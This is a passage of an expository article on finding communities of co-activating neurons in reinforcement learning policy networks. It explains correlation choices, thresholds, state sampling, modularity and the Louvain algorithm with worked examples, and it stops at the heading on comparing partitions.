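# Community structure in neural activations for interpreting reinforcement learning agents

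## Agents, policy networks and groups of neurons

Community structure in neural activations is the tendency of neurons in an artificial neural network to form groups whose outputs rise and fall together. Researchers look for such groups in reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error. The neural network that picks an agent's actions consists of a long list of learned numbers that are nearly impossible to interpret directly. If one group of neurons did a recognisable job, such as steering left and right, a person could check how it did that job, or switch it off, without following every neuron.

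This area of research is new. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) took a method that others had built for image classifiers and applied it to agents. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) instead trained agents so that separable groups of neurons would form.

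### An agent in a small grid

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Gross and Spieker also label states so that a program can check statements about the chance of reaching them.

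A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Training searches for a policy with a high expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

For a concrete case, take a simplified form of a task from Soligo and colleagues. The agent stands on a 4×4 grid and one square is the goal. The agent's input is two numbers: how many squares the goal lies to the right (negative if it lies to the left) and how many squares up (negative if down). It can move left, right, up or down. The reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a goal reached at step 3 is worth 0.73 and a goal reached at step 6 only 0.53, so short routes win. (The original task adds three moving obstacles, and a collision ends the run.)

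The policy network turns those two inputs into four scores, one per action. Soligo and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and output) of 32 neurons each. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a connection weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. The result is the neuron's activation for that state. Including its inputs and outputs, the grid agent's network has 70 nodes and 1,216 weights.

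Suppose one neuron in the first hidden layer has weight 1 on the horizontal distance, weight 0 on the vertical distance and no constant term. Its activation is 3 when the goal is three squares to the right, 1 when it is one square to the right, and 0 when it is to the left. A neighbour with weight 0.5 on the same input always outputs half as much. Across many states the two activations rise and fall together, and this association is called co-activation. A neuron that tracks the vertical distance has little co-activation with either. A co-activation graph records this association for every pair of nodes, and this toy network has 2,415 pairs.

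### Two ways to train the network

Deep Q-learning trains a network to output a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Gross and Spieker trained a taxi agent and a cleaning robot this way. The robot's network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons.

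Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an actor network, which gives each action a probability, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a clipping rule that removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its old value in one update, which keeps training stable. Soligo and colleagues used PPO and analysed the actor network.

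A group of neurons might mean something different in a Q-network than in an actor. In a Q-network, some neurons may track how good the situation is overall, raising or lowering all the scores equally without changing the choice of action. Such neurons are less useful in an actor, because only the differences between its scores affect what the agent does.

### The trouble with single neurons

Some individual neurons are easy to interpret. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) trained deep Q-learning agents on LunarLander, a simulated task in which a craft must land on two legs. For each neuron, they searched for a logical formula about the craft's state that is true when the neuron is active and false otherwise. They scored the fit as the number of states where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided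 by the number where at least one of these conditions is met. Neuron 19 matched "both legs on the ground" with a score of 0.984.

Neuron 41 scored even higher, 0.999, but its formula is convoluted. The neuron is active when the craft is high up, or moving fast sideways, or turning or drifting in a certain way with its right leg off the ground. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a detector of "high-energy" states. They may be right, but a formula that broad would also fit a neuron that is active most of the time, and their filter removed only neurons active in fewer than 5% of states. They also found that the fit between neurons and formulas falls steadily as layers get wider, although the wider networks solve the task too. This is discouraging for attempts to interpret large agents neuron by neuron.

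Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which each concept must produce a large activation and changing the activation must alter the behaviour associated with each concept.

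The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this hypothesis. A feature is some property of the input, such as "the goal is to the right", and each feature has a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. A third feature has to overlap with the others, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the rest. This interference is tolerable if few features are present at once. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same situation in robot policies, where a quantity such as the gripper action is spread over several coordinates and each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities.

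Mixed neurons do not prove superposition, though. In the grid example without the ReLU, neuron A could output the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, and neuron B the horizontal minus the vertical. Neither neuron would have a single meaning, but there would be only two features for two neurons, and half of A + B would be exactly the horizontal distance. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, so they define superposition by overlapping feature directions rather than by how individual neurons behave.

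The opposite problem is that a network may represent one thing in many places. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze. A layer about halfway through its network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They picked out by eye 11 channels that track the cheese's position. When they swapped in those channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, against 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Editing a single channel sometimes redirected the agent. Editing all 11 worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in places they had not found.

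### Groups as the unit, and a limit

Soligo and colleagues conclude that single neurons are too many, and too rarely meaningful alone, to serve as the unit of explanation, and they propose functional groups of neurons instead. An older experiment partly supports this. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained an agent to swing up a pole on a moving cart, then set blocks of neurons in its network to zero. In a layer of 400, silencing neurons 100 to 119 or neurons 270 to 289 made the agent fail, while silencing almost any other block of 20 left its performance near normal. So a small group can matter a great deal. But Meyes and colleagues chose each block by position, and the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the obvious next step is to group neurons by their activations.

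That only helps if the network uses different neurons for different functions. In the A-and-B example it does not, so no grouping of those two neurons will separate horizontal from vertical. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured how often this problem occurs. In networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they tested whether they could impair one of two unrelated tasks while sparing the other, and then do the reverse, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

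| What Saha and colleagues disabled | Score, softplus network | Score, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activation space | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. The tanh networks had separable parts that were not groups of neurons. None of these networks was a reinforcement learning agent, but a graph whose nodes are neurons would miss such parts in an agent too, so a failure to find groups of neurons does not show that a policy network has no parts. Such groups seem easier to find in networks with ReLU-like functions.

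Much of interpretability research has moved from neurons to directions. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Groups of neurons have practical advantages because researchers can find them without training a second network and can easily switch them off.

### Clusters of neurons, clusters of states, and built-in modules

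Studies of quite different things go under similar names. An agent's activations can be arranged in a table with one row for each state the agent visited and one column for each neuron. Community detection in a co-activation graph groups the columns, putting neurons that behave alike together.

Sorting the rows shows which situations the network represents similarly. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, do this for agents that play Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They added a component that reduces the network's features for each frame to two dimensions and assigns the frame to a cluster. In the game Ninja, the clusters correspond to stretches of play that a person can describe in words, and human raters mostly agreed that the clusters made sense. This result does not show which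 neurons are responsible for the clusters.

Engineers can also build modules into a network, for instance by giving it separate blocks and a mechanism that routes each input to one of them. The grouping is then known in advance, but experiments are still needed to show whether each block develops its own function. The modules in Soligo and colleagues' agents are only partly built in. Training penalises long-distance connections, which encourages groups to form, but it does not dictate which neurons belong together or what a group should do.

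### Communities and modules

A community is a group, found by an algorithm, whose members have stronger links to each other than to the rest of the graph. A module is a group with a function of its own, which only a test can establish. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues make much the same distinction between neurons that cluster in a graph and neurons that perform a subtask. Some researchers are less careful, such as Gross and Spieker, who describe densely connected clusters as functional modules based only on the clustering.

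In the grid, suppose an algorithm puts 14 of the 64 hidden neurons into one community, and we set their activations to zero and run the agent. If the agent wanders at random, the community matters, but disabling any 14 neurons might have the same effect. There is a good case for two modules if the agent still moves correctly up and down but can no longer find its way left or right, and disabling another community has the opposite effect.

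### The origin in brain research

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) say in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* that the approach behind their co-activation graph for image classifiers comes from neuroscience. Neuroscientists distinguish the brain's physical wiring from its functional connectivity, and treat regions that are active in step as one functional network. In an early study described in the review *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain*, Dodel and colleagues correlated signals from brain scans during finger tapping, kept the correlations above a threshold and found clusters in the resulting graph. They noticed that the threshold strongly influenced the result. After decades of collecting data, neuroscientists still have not agreed on how many networks there are. Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025), in *A network correspondence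 toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*, compared 16 brain atlases and found between 7 and 25 networks, while a survey of scientists produced firm agreement on the names of only three. Artificial networks have a large advantage here because a researcher can record every neuron and disable any of them.

### The order of an analysis

An analysis of an agent starts with a choice of states, since the activations of two neurons may be correlated in one part of the task and not in another. The researcher records every activation in those states, computes the co-activations and builds a graph from them. An algorithm then searches the graph for communities, usually by raising a modularity score, which compares the links inside groups with what would be expected by chance. If a trained agent has a verified safety property, the researcher can choose exactly the states that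 the property covers. The researcher can also build a second graph from the connection weights and compare it with the first, and training can shape those weights so that the groups separate more clearly. Disabling a community then tests whether it is a module. Researchers can go on to try the method on other environments and larger agents, and see whether it exposes flaws in a policy that they would miss by watching the agent's behaviour.

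## Turning recorded activations into a graph

To build a co-activation graph, a researcher needs only a trained network and some inputs to run through it. Horta and Mileo (2019), in *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, introduced these graphs for image classifiers, and Horta and colleagues gave a formal definition two years later. For an agent, the steps are:

1. Choose n states.
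2. Feed each state to the policy network and record every activation in a table with one row per state and one column per neuron.
3. Compute the correlation between every pair of columns, which is a number from −1 to 1.
4. Draw one node per neuron and join each pair with an edge whose weight is their correlation. Many researchers then delete the weak edges.

A weight graph has edges only between neighbouring layers, because an ordinary feed-forward network has no weights anywhere else. A co-activation graph can join any two neurons, even in the same layer or several layers apart. It also includes the output nodes, which are useful because people already know what they mean. They represent classes, such as "sandal", in a classifier and the scores for actions, such as "left", in an agent.

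### Two formulas and a worked example

The Pearson correlation measures how close two neurons come to a straight-line relationship. If neuron a has activation aₜ in state t and its average over all the states is ā, and likewise for neuron b, then

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²]

The numerator is positive if the two neurons tend to be above their averages in the same states. The denominator rescales the result so that large activations alone do not produce large correlations.

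The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. A neuron's lowest activation gets rank 1, the next lowest gets rank 2, and tied activations share their average rank. If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to 1 − 6Σdₜ² / [n(n² − 1)], where dₜ is the difference between the two neurons' ranks in state t. The Spearman correlation is 1 whenever one neuron's activation always increases with the other's, even if the relationship is nonlinear.

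Suppose we record four hidden neurons of the grid agent in five states. Neuron A outputs the horizontal distance to the goal plus 2. Neuron B, in the next layer, equals A when A is at most 3, and above that it rises six times as fast. Neuron C outputs the vertical distance to the goal plus 2. Neuron D outputs how far the goal is to the left, or 0 if it is not to the left.

| Squares to the right, squares up | A | B | C | D |
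|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| −1, −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Neuron A has an average activation of 2 over the five states, so its deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Neuron B has an average of 3, so its deviations are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. The products of the paired deviations are 6, 2, 0, 0 and 12, which add up to 20. The squared deviations add up to 10 for A and 50 for B, so the Pearson correlation is r = 20/√500 ≈ 0.89. The Spearman correlation is 1, because ordering the states by A's activation gives the same order as ordering them by B's.

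| Pair | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A and D | −0.88 | −0.89 |
| B and C | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| B and D | −0.63 | −0.89 |
| C and D | 0.00 | −0.11 |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations differ most for pairs that include B. B's activation of 9 in the last state dominates the Pearson formula, and C is also high in that state. Spearman uses only the rank of that 9, which is the highest of the five values.

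Horta and colleagues chose Spearman correlation because they did not expect the relationships between neurons to be linear, while Soligo and colleagues used Pearson correlation for their agents. Gross and Spieker write only "Corr" in their definition and do not specify which correlation they used, whether they applied a threshold or how they handled negative values, so a reader cannot rebuild their graphs from the paper alone.

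Neither formula detects every relationship. A neuron that outputs the horizontal distance regardless of direction would have activations of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 in these states. Its correlation with A would be 0 by both measures, even though the same input completely determines the activations of both neurons.

Horta and colleagues keep only correlations above 0.3. Under this rule, A, B and C form a triangle and D has no edges. This is a bad summary of the network, because C has nothing to do with the horizontal distance, while D receives the same input as A. C is connected to A and B because too few states were used, and D is isolated because the rule discards negative correlations.

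### What the first graphs showed about image classifiers

Horta and colleagues trained one small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. For CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, they used MobileNetV2, a much deeper network. Each dataset has ten classes and 10,000 test images.

All three networks contain convolutional filters. A filter applies the same small calculation at every position in an image, so it outputs a grid of numbers instead of a single activation. Horta and colleagues averaged each grid into one number. They acknowledge that this loses information about location. The loss could be worse for an agent than for a classifier. For example, some channels in the maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues track the cheese, and each channel's average might be nearly the same wherever the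 cheese is.

In the graph of MobileNetV2, the threshold of 0.3 left 184,144 edges among 4,012 nodes, which is 2.3% of the possible pairs.

Horta (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, tested whether the remaining edges reflect what the network does. For each class, Horta picked the hidden neurons most strongly correlated with that class's output and switched them on artificially. In the clothing network, switching on seven neurons was enough to produce the intended prediction for all ten classes. In the digit network, the procedure produced the intended class 80% of the time. Because guessing would succeed 10% of the time and the neurons came from a layer that does not feed directly into the output, these results are decent evidence that the edges carry real information.

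For every pair of classes, Horta and colleagues also measured the share of correlated neurons that the two classes have in common and counted how often the network confused them. The Spearman correlation between the share of common neurons and the number of confusions was 0.50 for digits and 0.66 for clothes. They attribute most of the mistakes to classes with many shared neurons, and suggest retraining those neurons.

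The evidence doesn't show that shared neurons cause the network to confuse shirts with coats. A shirt looks like a coat, so a picture of a shirt raises the scores for both classes. Both outputs will then correlate with many of the same neurons, and the network will sometimes pick the wrong class. The resemblance could therefore explain both the overlap and the mistakes.

The communities in the graphs mostly grouped classes in a sensible way:

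| Network | First community | Second community | Third community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt | trouser, dress | sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot |
| CIFAR-10 | deer, dog, horse | frog, bird, cat | airplane, ship, truck, automobile |
| MNIST | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 3 |

When Horta and colleagues set the algorithm to look for larger communities, the two animal groups merged. The digit groups have no obvious meaning. Horta's team then repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis on a copy of MobileNetV2 with random weights. Every community in that graph mixed animals with vehicles, and the modularity score fell from 0.489 to 0.22. This control is valuable partly because it shows that a network that has learned nothing still has some community structure, so a modest score for a trained agent means little without a similar comparison.

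These results concern the ten output nodes in each graph. Horta and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether the hidden neurons in the animal community respond to parts of animals.

They tested individual hidden neurons by removing them one after another and measuring the loss of accuracy. They ranked the neurons by PageRank, a score that is high for a node with strong edges to other high-scoring nodes. Removing the highest-ranked neurons first caused a large loss of accuracy in all three networks, while accuracy stayed stable for much longer when they removed the lowest-ranked first. A simpler ranking, by the sum of each neuron's edge weights, was unreliable. It placed important neurons near the top on CIFAR-10 and near the bottom on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST the order of removal made little difference.

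### Choosing the states

Researchers must choose which states to record an agent's activations on, because agents don't come with ready-made test sets as image classifiers do. They can run the policy and record the states it visits or, in a small environment, use a model checker to list every state the policy can reach. Gross and Spieker used a model checker.

Activations recorded while the agent acts give a different graph from activations computed over a list of states, even if both cover the same states. A state appears in the recording once for every visit, so a corridor that the agent crosses in every episode has a large influence on the correlations. The list includes each state once, even those the agent almost never reaches. The recording is therefore better for describing typical behaviour, and the list for finding out what the network does in rare situations.

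The number of states also matters, because two unrelated neurons will have some correlation by chance in any finite set of states. If the states are independent, this chance correlation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of states. For the five states in the example, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correlation of 0.40 between A and C could easily be due to chance. If the agent and the goal started on random squares and we recorded thousands of starting states, this correlation would shrink to about 0.

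A network with 2,048 hidden neurons, like that of the cleaning robot, has about 2.1 million pairs. If all of them were unrelated and had normally distributed activations, a threshold of 0.3 would let through this many:

| States | Chance spread of a correlation | Unrelated pairs above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | about 360,000 |
| 206 | 0.07 | about 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | none |

The smaller numbers are realistic, since Gross and Spieker analysed their taxi agent with sets of 12 and 206 states. Each set contains every state relevant to a safety property, rather than a random sample, so the correlations are exact for those states. But an exact correlation over 12 states is still poor evidence that two neurons have the same function, because neurons with quite different functions can easily have correlated activations over so few states.

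A small set of states also limits how varied the neurons' activations can be. Once we subtract a neuron's average, its activations across n states add up to zero, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely. The correlation matrix therefore has rank at most n − 1, however many neurons there are. With 12 states, these centered activations are linear combinations of at most 11 independent patterns, even in a network of 2,048 neurons. With so few patterns, some neurons have to resemble each other, and a community algorithm will find groups among them.

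Having too few samples for the number of nodes is also a common problem in finance, genetics and brain science, where researchers build graphs from correlations. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) review these graphs in *Introduction to correlation networks* and warn that estimates fail unless there are many more samples than nodes. One response is to test each edge for statistical significance. The usual correction for multiple tests divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. With 2.1 million pairs, an edge would then need a correlation of about 0.38 if estimated from 206 states, and about 0.98 if estimated from 12. Masuda and colleagues consider this correction too strict for most graphs and recommend a milder one that limits the share of false edges.

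Consecutive steps of an episode are very similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent states. Suppose two neurons' activations each have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. By a standard approximation, 10,000 consecutive steps then tell us only about as much about the correlation between the two neurons as 1,050 independent states would. It is better to record a few steps from each of many episodes than every step from a few.

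Agents with memory often use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Horta cautions that correlations may not accurately represent the interactions in such networks. If one neuron affects another only at the following step, a correlation between activations at the same step can miss that effect.

### Neurons that never vary

A neuron with the same activation in every state never deviates from its average, so the denominator of the Pearson formula is 0 and the correlation is undefined. This is common with ReLU, which outputs 0 for every negative sum. In the grid, a neuron that is active only when the goal is three squares to the right would output 0 in all five example states.

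Researchers can leave silent neurons out or keep them as nodes without edges. Either choice is fine for a single graph, but both complicate comparisons between graphs. Leaving silent neurons out can give two graphs different nodes, since a neuron might be silent in one set of states and active in another. Keeping them means that two graphs that share thousands of silent neurons will look more similar than they should.

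Neurons that are almost always silent are more misleading. If two neurons are both active in the same single state and output 0 everywhere else, their correlation is exactly 1 by either formula. No threshold will remove the edge between them, even though one shared state is weak evidence that they are related.

### Negative correlations and weak edges

Horta dropped negative correlations because many graph algorithms cannot handle negative edge weights. Another common solution is to take the absolute value, as in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025). Masuda and colleagues point out that both solutions discard information. For instance, a negative edge could help a community detection algorithm by indicating that two neurons belong in different groups.

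The treatment of negative correlations affects which groups can appear in an agent's network. Neurons that are active when the goal is to the left tend to correlate negatively with neurons that are active when it is to the right. These neurons will probably fall into separate communities if the graph leaves out negative edges, but they can form a single community for horizontal movement if it uses absolute values. Neither grouping is wrong, but a researcher who reports that a network separates "left" from "right" should check that the separation isn't a result of how the graph handles signs.

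The case for absolute values is stronger in networks that use tanh. Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights reverses the sign of its activation but doesn't change the network's output. The sign of a correlation between two such neurons is therefore arbitrary. ReLU neurons lack this symmetry because they output zero when their summed input is negative.

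The threshold is just as hard to justify. Horta chose 0.3 because a higher value disconnected some output classes from the rest of the graph. This is a reasonable way to keep the graph connected, but 0.3 may not suit another network. Horta and colleagues list the threshold's influence on their community and centrality results as a limitation. According to Masuda and colleagues, fields that have used such graphs for decades still have no agreed way to choose a threshold, and their results often depend on it.

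Thresholds can also create structure. If two neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so strong edges tend to form triangles. Masuda and colleagues note that triangles are common even in thresholded graphs of random, independent data, at least when the remaining edges all have equal weight. Horta and colleagues kept the weights of the remaining edges, which preserves more information.

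Recent studies of other kinds of networks choose edges in different ways. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) examines neurons in language models over 1,000 pieces of text and uses a low threshold of 0.1. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) keeps the 20 strongest edges of each unit instead of using a fixed threshold. This keeps every unit in the graph, but even a unit with no strong correlations gets 20 edges. That study has 4,096 units and 1,000 samples, so its correlation matrix has rank at most 999.

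| Source | Correlation | Negative values | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta and colleagues | Spearman | dropped | above 0.3 |
| Soligo and colleagues | Pearson | kept | all |
| *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* | Pearson | made positive | all |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Pearson | kept | below −0.1 or above 0.1 |
| *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* | Pearson | kept | 20 strongest per unit |

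Because the graph can be built in many ways, it would be sensible to build several versions and trust only the communities that appear in most of them.

### Why two neurons correlate

Two neurons can correlate for at least three reasons, and an edge does not show which one applies, even with plenty of states and a good threshold.

One neuron may drive the other. In the worked example, B receives a connection from A and rises because A rises.

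Two neurons may also be correlated because they receive the same input. A and D are not connected, but both depend on the horizontal distance, so their correlation is −0.88. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of living neurons. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (2025) cautions that the links a model infers between neurons will often reflect shared inputs rather than direct connections.

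Finally, the environment may cause two different inputs to vary together. Suppose every episode starts with the agent in the bottom-left corner of the grid and the goal in the top-right corner. Both distances start at 3 and shrink as the agent approaches. If the agent alternates between moving right and moving up, the Pearson correlation between A and C over the six steps is 0.85. If it goes all the way right and then all the way up, the correlation is 0.57. The neurons and their weights are the same in both cases, and neither neuron uses the other's input, so the correlation comes entirely from the starting positions and the route.

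Soligo and colleagues found a natural example in the video game Pong, where the computer opponent follows the ball, so its position closely matches the ball's. A neuron that responds to one position will therefore correlate with a neuron that responds to the other, although a change in the opponent's strategy could immediately break the correlation.

Neurons can also correlate because of a trend that affects the whole network. For example, many of them may become more active as the agent gets closer to a reward. *Constructing networks by filtering correlation matrices* (2019) argues that the usual baseline, in which every node is independent noise, cannot filter out these correlations. It proposes keeping an edge only if a more realistic baseline, such as one that includes the common trend, cannot explain it.

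Partial correlation is the standard tool for removing indirect links. It measures how strongly two neurons correlate after subtracting what a linear formula can predict from the other neurons. Masuda and colleagues explain that the ordinary calculation needs at least as many states as neurons, and that the result is noisier than a plain correlation unless states far outnumber neurons. Partial correlation may also remove too much in a policy network. All 64 hidden neurons of the simplified grid agent are exact functions of the same two inputs, so a linear formula can often predict any one of them almost perfectly from the others, leaving very little to correlate.

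Researchers have more control over links that come from the environment, because they can choose which states to record. In the grid, they could put the agent and the goal on random squares, which would remove the correlation between A and C. In Pong, they could place the opponent and the ball independently. But the agent never met such states in training, so its neurons may behave differently there than in a real game.

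## Finding communities and central neurons in the graph

A co-activation graph usually has too many edges to read one by one, so researchers search it for communities and rank its nodes by centrality. Gross and Spieker use two standard tools, the Louvain algorithm to find communities and PageRank to rank nodes. Both come from the study of ordinary networks, such as phone calls between people or links between web pages, and some of their assumptions don't hold for correlations.

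### The modularity score

A partition assigns every node to exactly one community. The usual way to rate a partition is the modularity score Q, the share of edge weight that lies inside communities minus the share expected there by chance. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, write it for weighted graphs as

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

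- Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j.
- kᵢ is the total weight of node i's edges. If every edge has weight 1, this is the node's degree, the number of edges it has.
- m is the total edge weight in the graph. The sum covers each pair in both orders, which is why the formula divides by 2m.
- δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise.

The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the null model, or random baseline. If every edge were cut in half and the halves were joined at random, each of node i's kᵢ halves would have a chance of about kⱼ/2m of meeting one of node j's, so the expected number of edges between them is about kᵢkⱼ/2m. Each node keeps its degree, so two nodes with many edges need more than one edge between them to exceed the baseline.

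Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the same score in a form that is easier to compute by hand. They sum l/L − (d/2L)² over the communities, where L is the number of edges in the graph, l is the number of edges inside the community, and d is the sum of its nodes' degrees.

Take two triangles, with nodes 1, 2 and 3 in one and nodes 4, 5 and 6 in the other, and join them by an edge between nodes 3 and 4. The graph has 7 edges. Each triangle contains 3 of them, and its degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If each triangle is a community,

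Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

Putting all six nodes in one community gives 0, and leaving each node on its own gives −0.17.

The highest possible score depends on the number of groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that a graph of k equal groups with no edges between them scores 1 − 1/k, so two such groups score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. One policy network may therefore score higher than another just because it has more groups. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) also found, in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, that the maximum score depends strongly on network size, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable.

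### The Louvain algorithm on six nodes

Nobody knows a fast way to find the partition with the highest Q in a large graph. Blondel and colleagues introduced a fast approximate method, now known as the Louvain algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Put each node in its own community.
2. Visit the nodes in turn. Move each one to the neighbouring community that raises Q the most, or leave it in place if no move raises Q.
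3. Keep visiting nodes until no single move helps.
4. Turn each community into one node. Edges between two communities become a single edge with their total weight, and edges inside a community become a loop.
5. Repeat from step 2 on the smaller graph until Q stops rising.

If a node on its own joins a community, Q changes by w/m − kK/2m², where w is the weight of the edges between them, k is the node's total edge weight and K is the community's. In the two triangles m is 7, and visiting the nodes in numerical order gives these moves:

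| Node visited | Change in Q for each option, starting from the node alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | with 2: +0.10; with 3: +0.08 | joins 2 |
| 2 | with 1: +0.10; with 3: +0.08 | stays with 1 |
| 3 | with 1 and 2: +0.16; with 4: +0.05 | joins 1 and 2 |
| 4 | with 5: +0.08; with 6: +0.08; with 1, 2 and 3: −0.07 | joins 5 after a tie |
| 5 | with 4: +0.08; with 6: +0.10 | leaves 4 and joins 6 |
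| 6 | with 5: +0.10; with 4: +0.08 | stays with 5 |
| 4, second visit | with 5 and 6: +0.16; with 1, 2 and 3: −0.07 | joins 5 and 6 |

The algorithm has now found the two triangles. It turns each into a node and joins the two nodes by an edge of weight 1. Merging the two nodes would lower Q from 0.36 to 0, so it stops.

Blondel and colleagues ran the algorithm on a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. The algorithm can also recover real groups when the graph has them. They gave it only the phone calls of 2.6 million customers in Belgium, where most people speak French or Dutch, and it found 36 communities with more than 10,000 customers. In all but one of these, over 85% of the members had the same language.

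### Different runs, different communities

The algorithm returns the same result for the two triangles in every visiting order, but its result can vary for a ring of six nodes, each linked to its two neighbours. The ring can be split into neighbouring pairs in two ways and into groups of three neighbouring nodes in three ways. All five partitions have the same Q of 0.17, the maximum for this graph, so the partition returned depends on the order of the nodes and on how the algorithm breaks ties. A researcher who runs it only once would see clear communities even though the ring has none.

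Larger graphs have the same problem even if their groups are real. Good and colleagues calculated that if a graph has 20 sparsely connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005, and the groups can be combined in more than 500,000 ways. In three real metabolic networks, partitions with nearly the same score disagreed about which nodes belonged to the largest communities. Blondel and colleagues found in early tests that the visiting order had little effect on Q, but the order could still affect which nodes are grouped together.

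The usual remedy is consensus clustering, which Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, tested with several algorithms:

1. Run the algorithm many times with different random orders.
2. For each pair of nodes, record the share of runs that put them in the same community.
3. Set shares below a threshold to zero and treat the rest as the edge weights of a new graph.
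4. Run the algorithm many times on the new graph, and repeat the whole procedure until all runs agree.

Tests of consensus clustering used artificial graphs of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes with known communities and combined 150 runs of a community detection method on each graph. For Louvain and the other methods plotted, the consensus was closer to the true communities than the average single run was. This is encouraging, but the test graphs had only about 20 edges per node, and the result may not hold for co-activation graphs, which can have an edge between every pair of neurons.

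There is no standard number of runs. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) illustrates the method with 100. In *GCnet*, a study of gene networks, Brandt, Nowick and Qin (2025) add runs in blocks of 1,000 until the shares barely change. This seems better than a fixed number because it shows whether there were enough runs. The choice of threshold in step 3 can also affect the result, as *Community detection in networks* (2016) points out.

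The shares from step 2 are worth looking at before clustering them again. In the ring, all six neighbouring pairs would be together about equally often, which would show that the graph has no stable groups. The network neuroscience review also warns that some nodes may have no clear community. A final partition hides this because it assigns every node to one.

### Comparing two partitions

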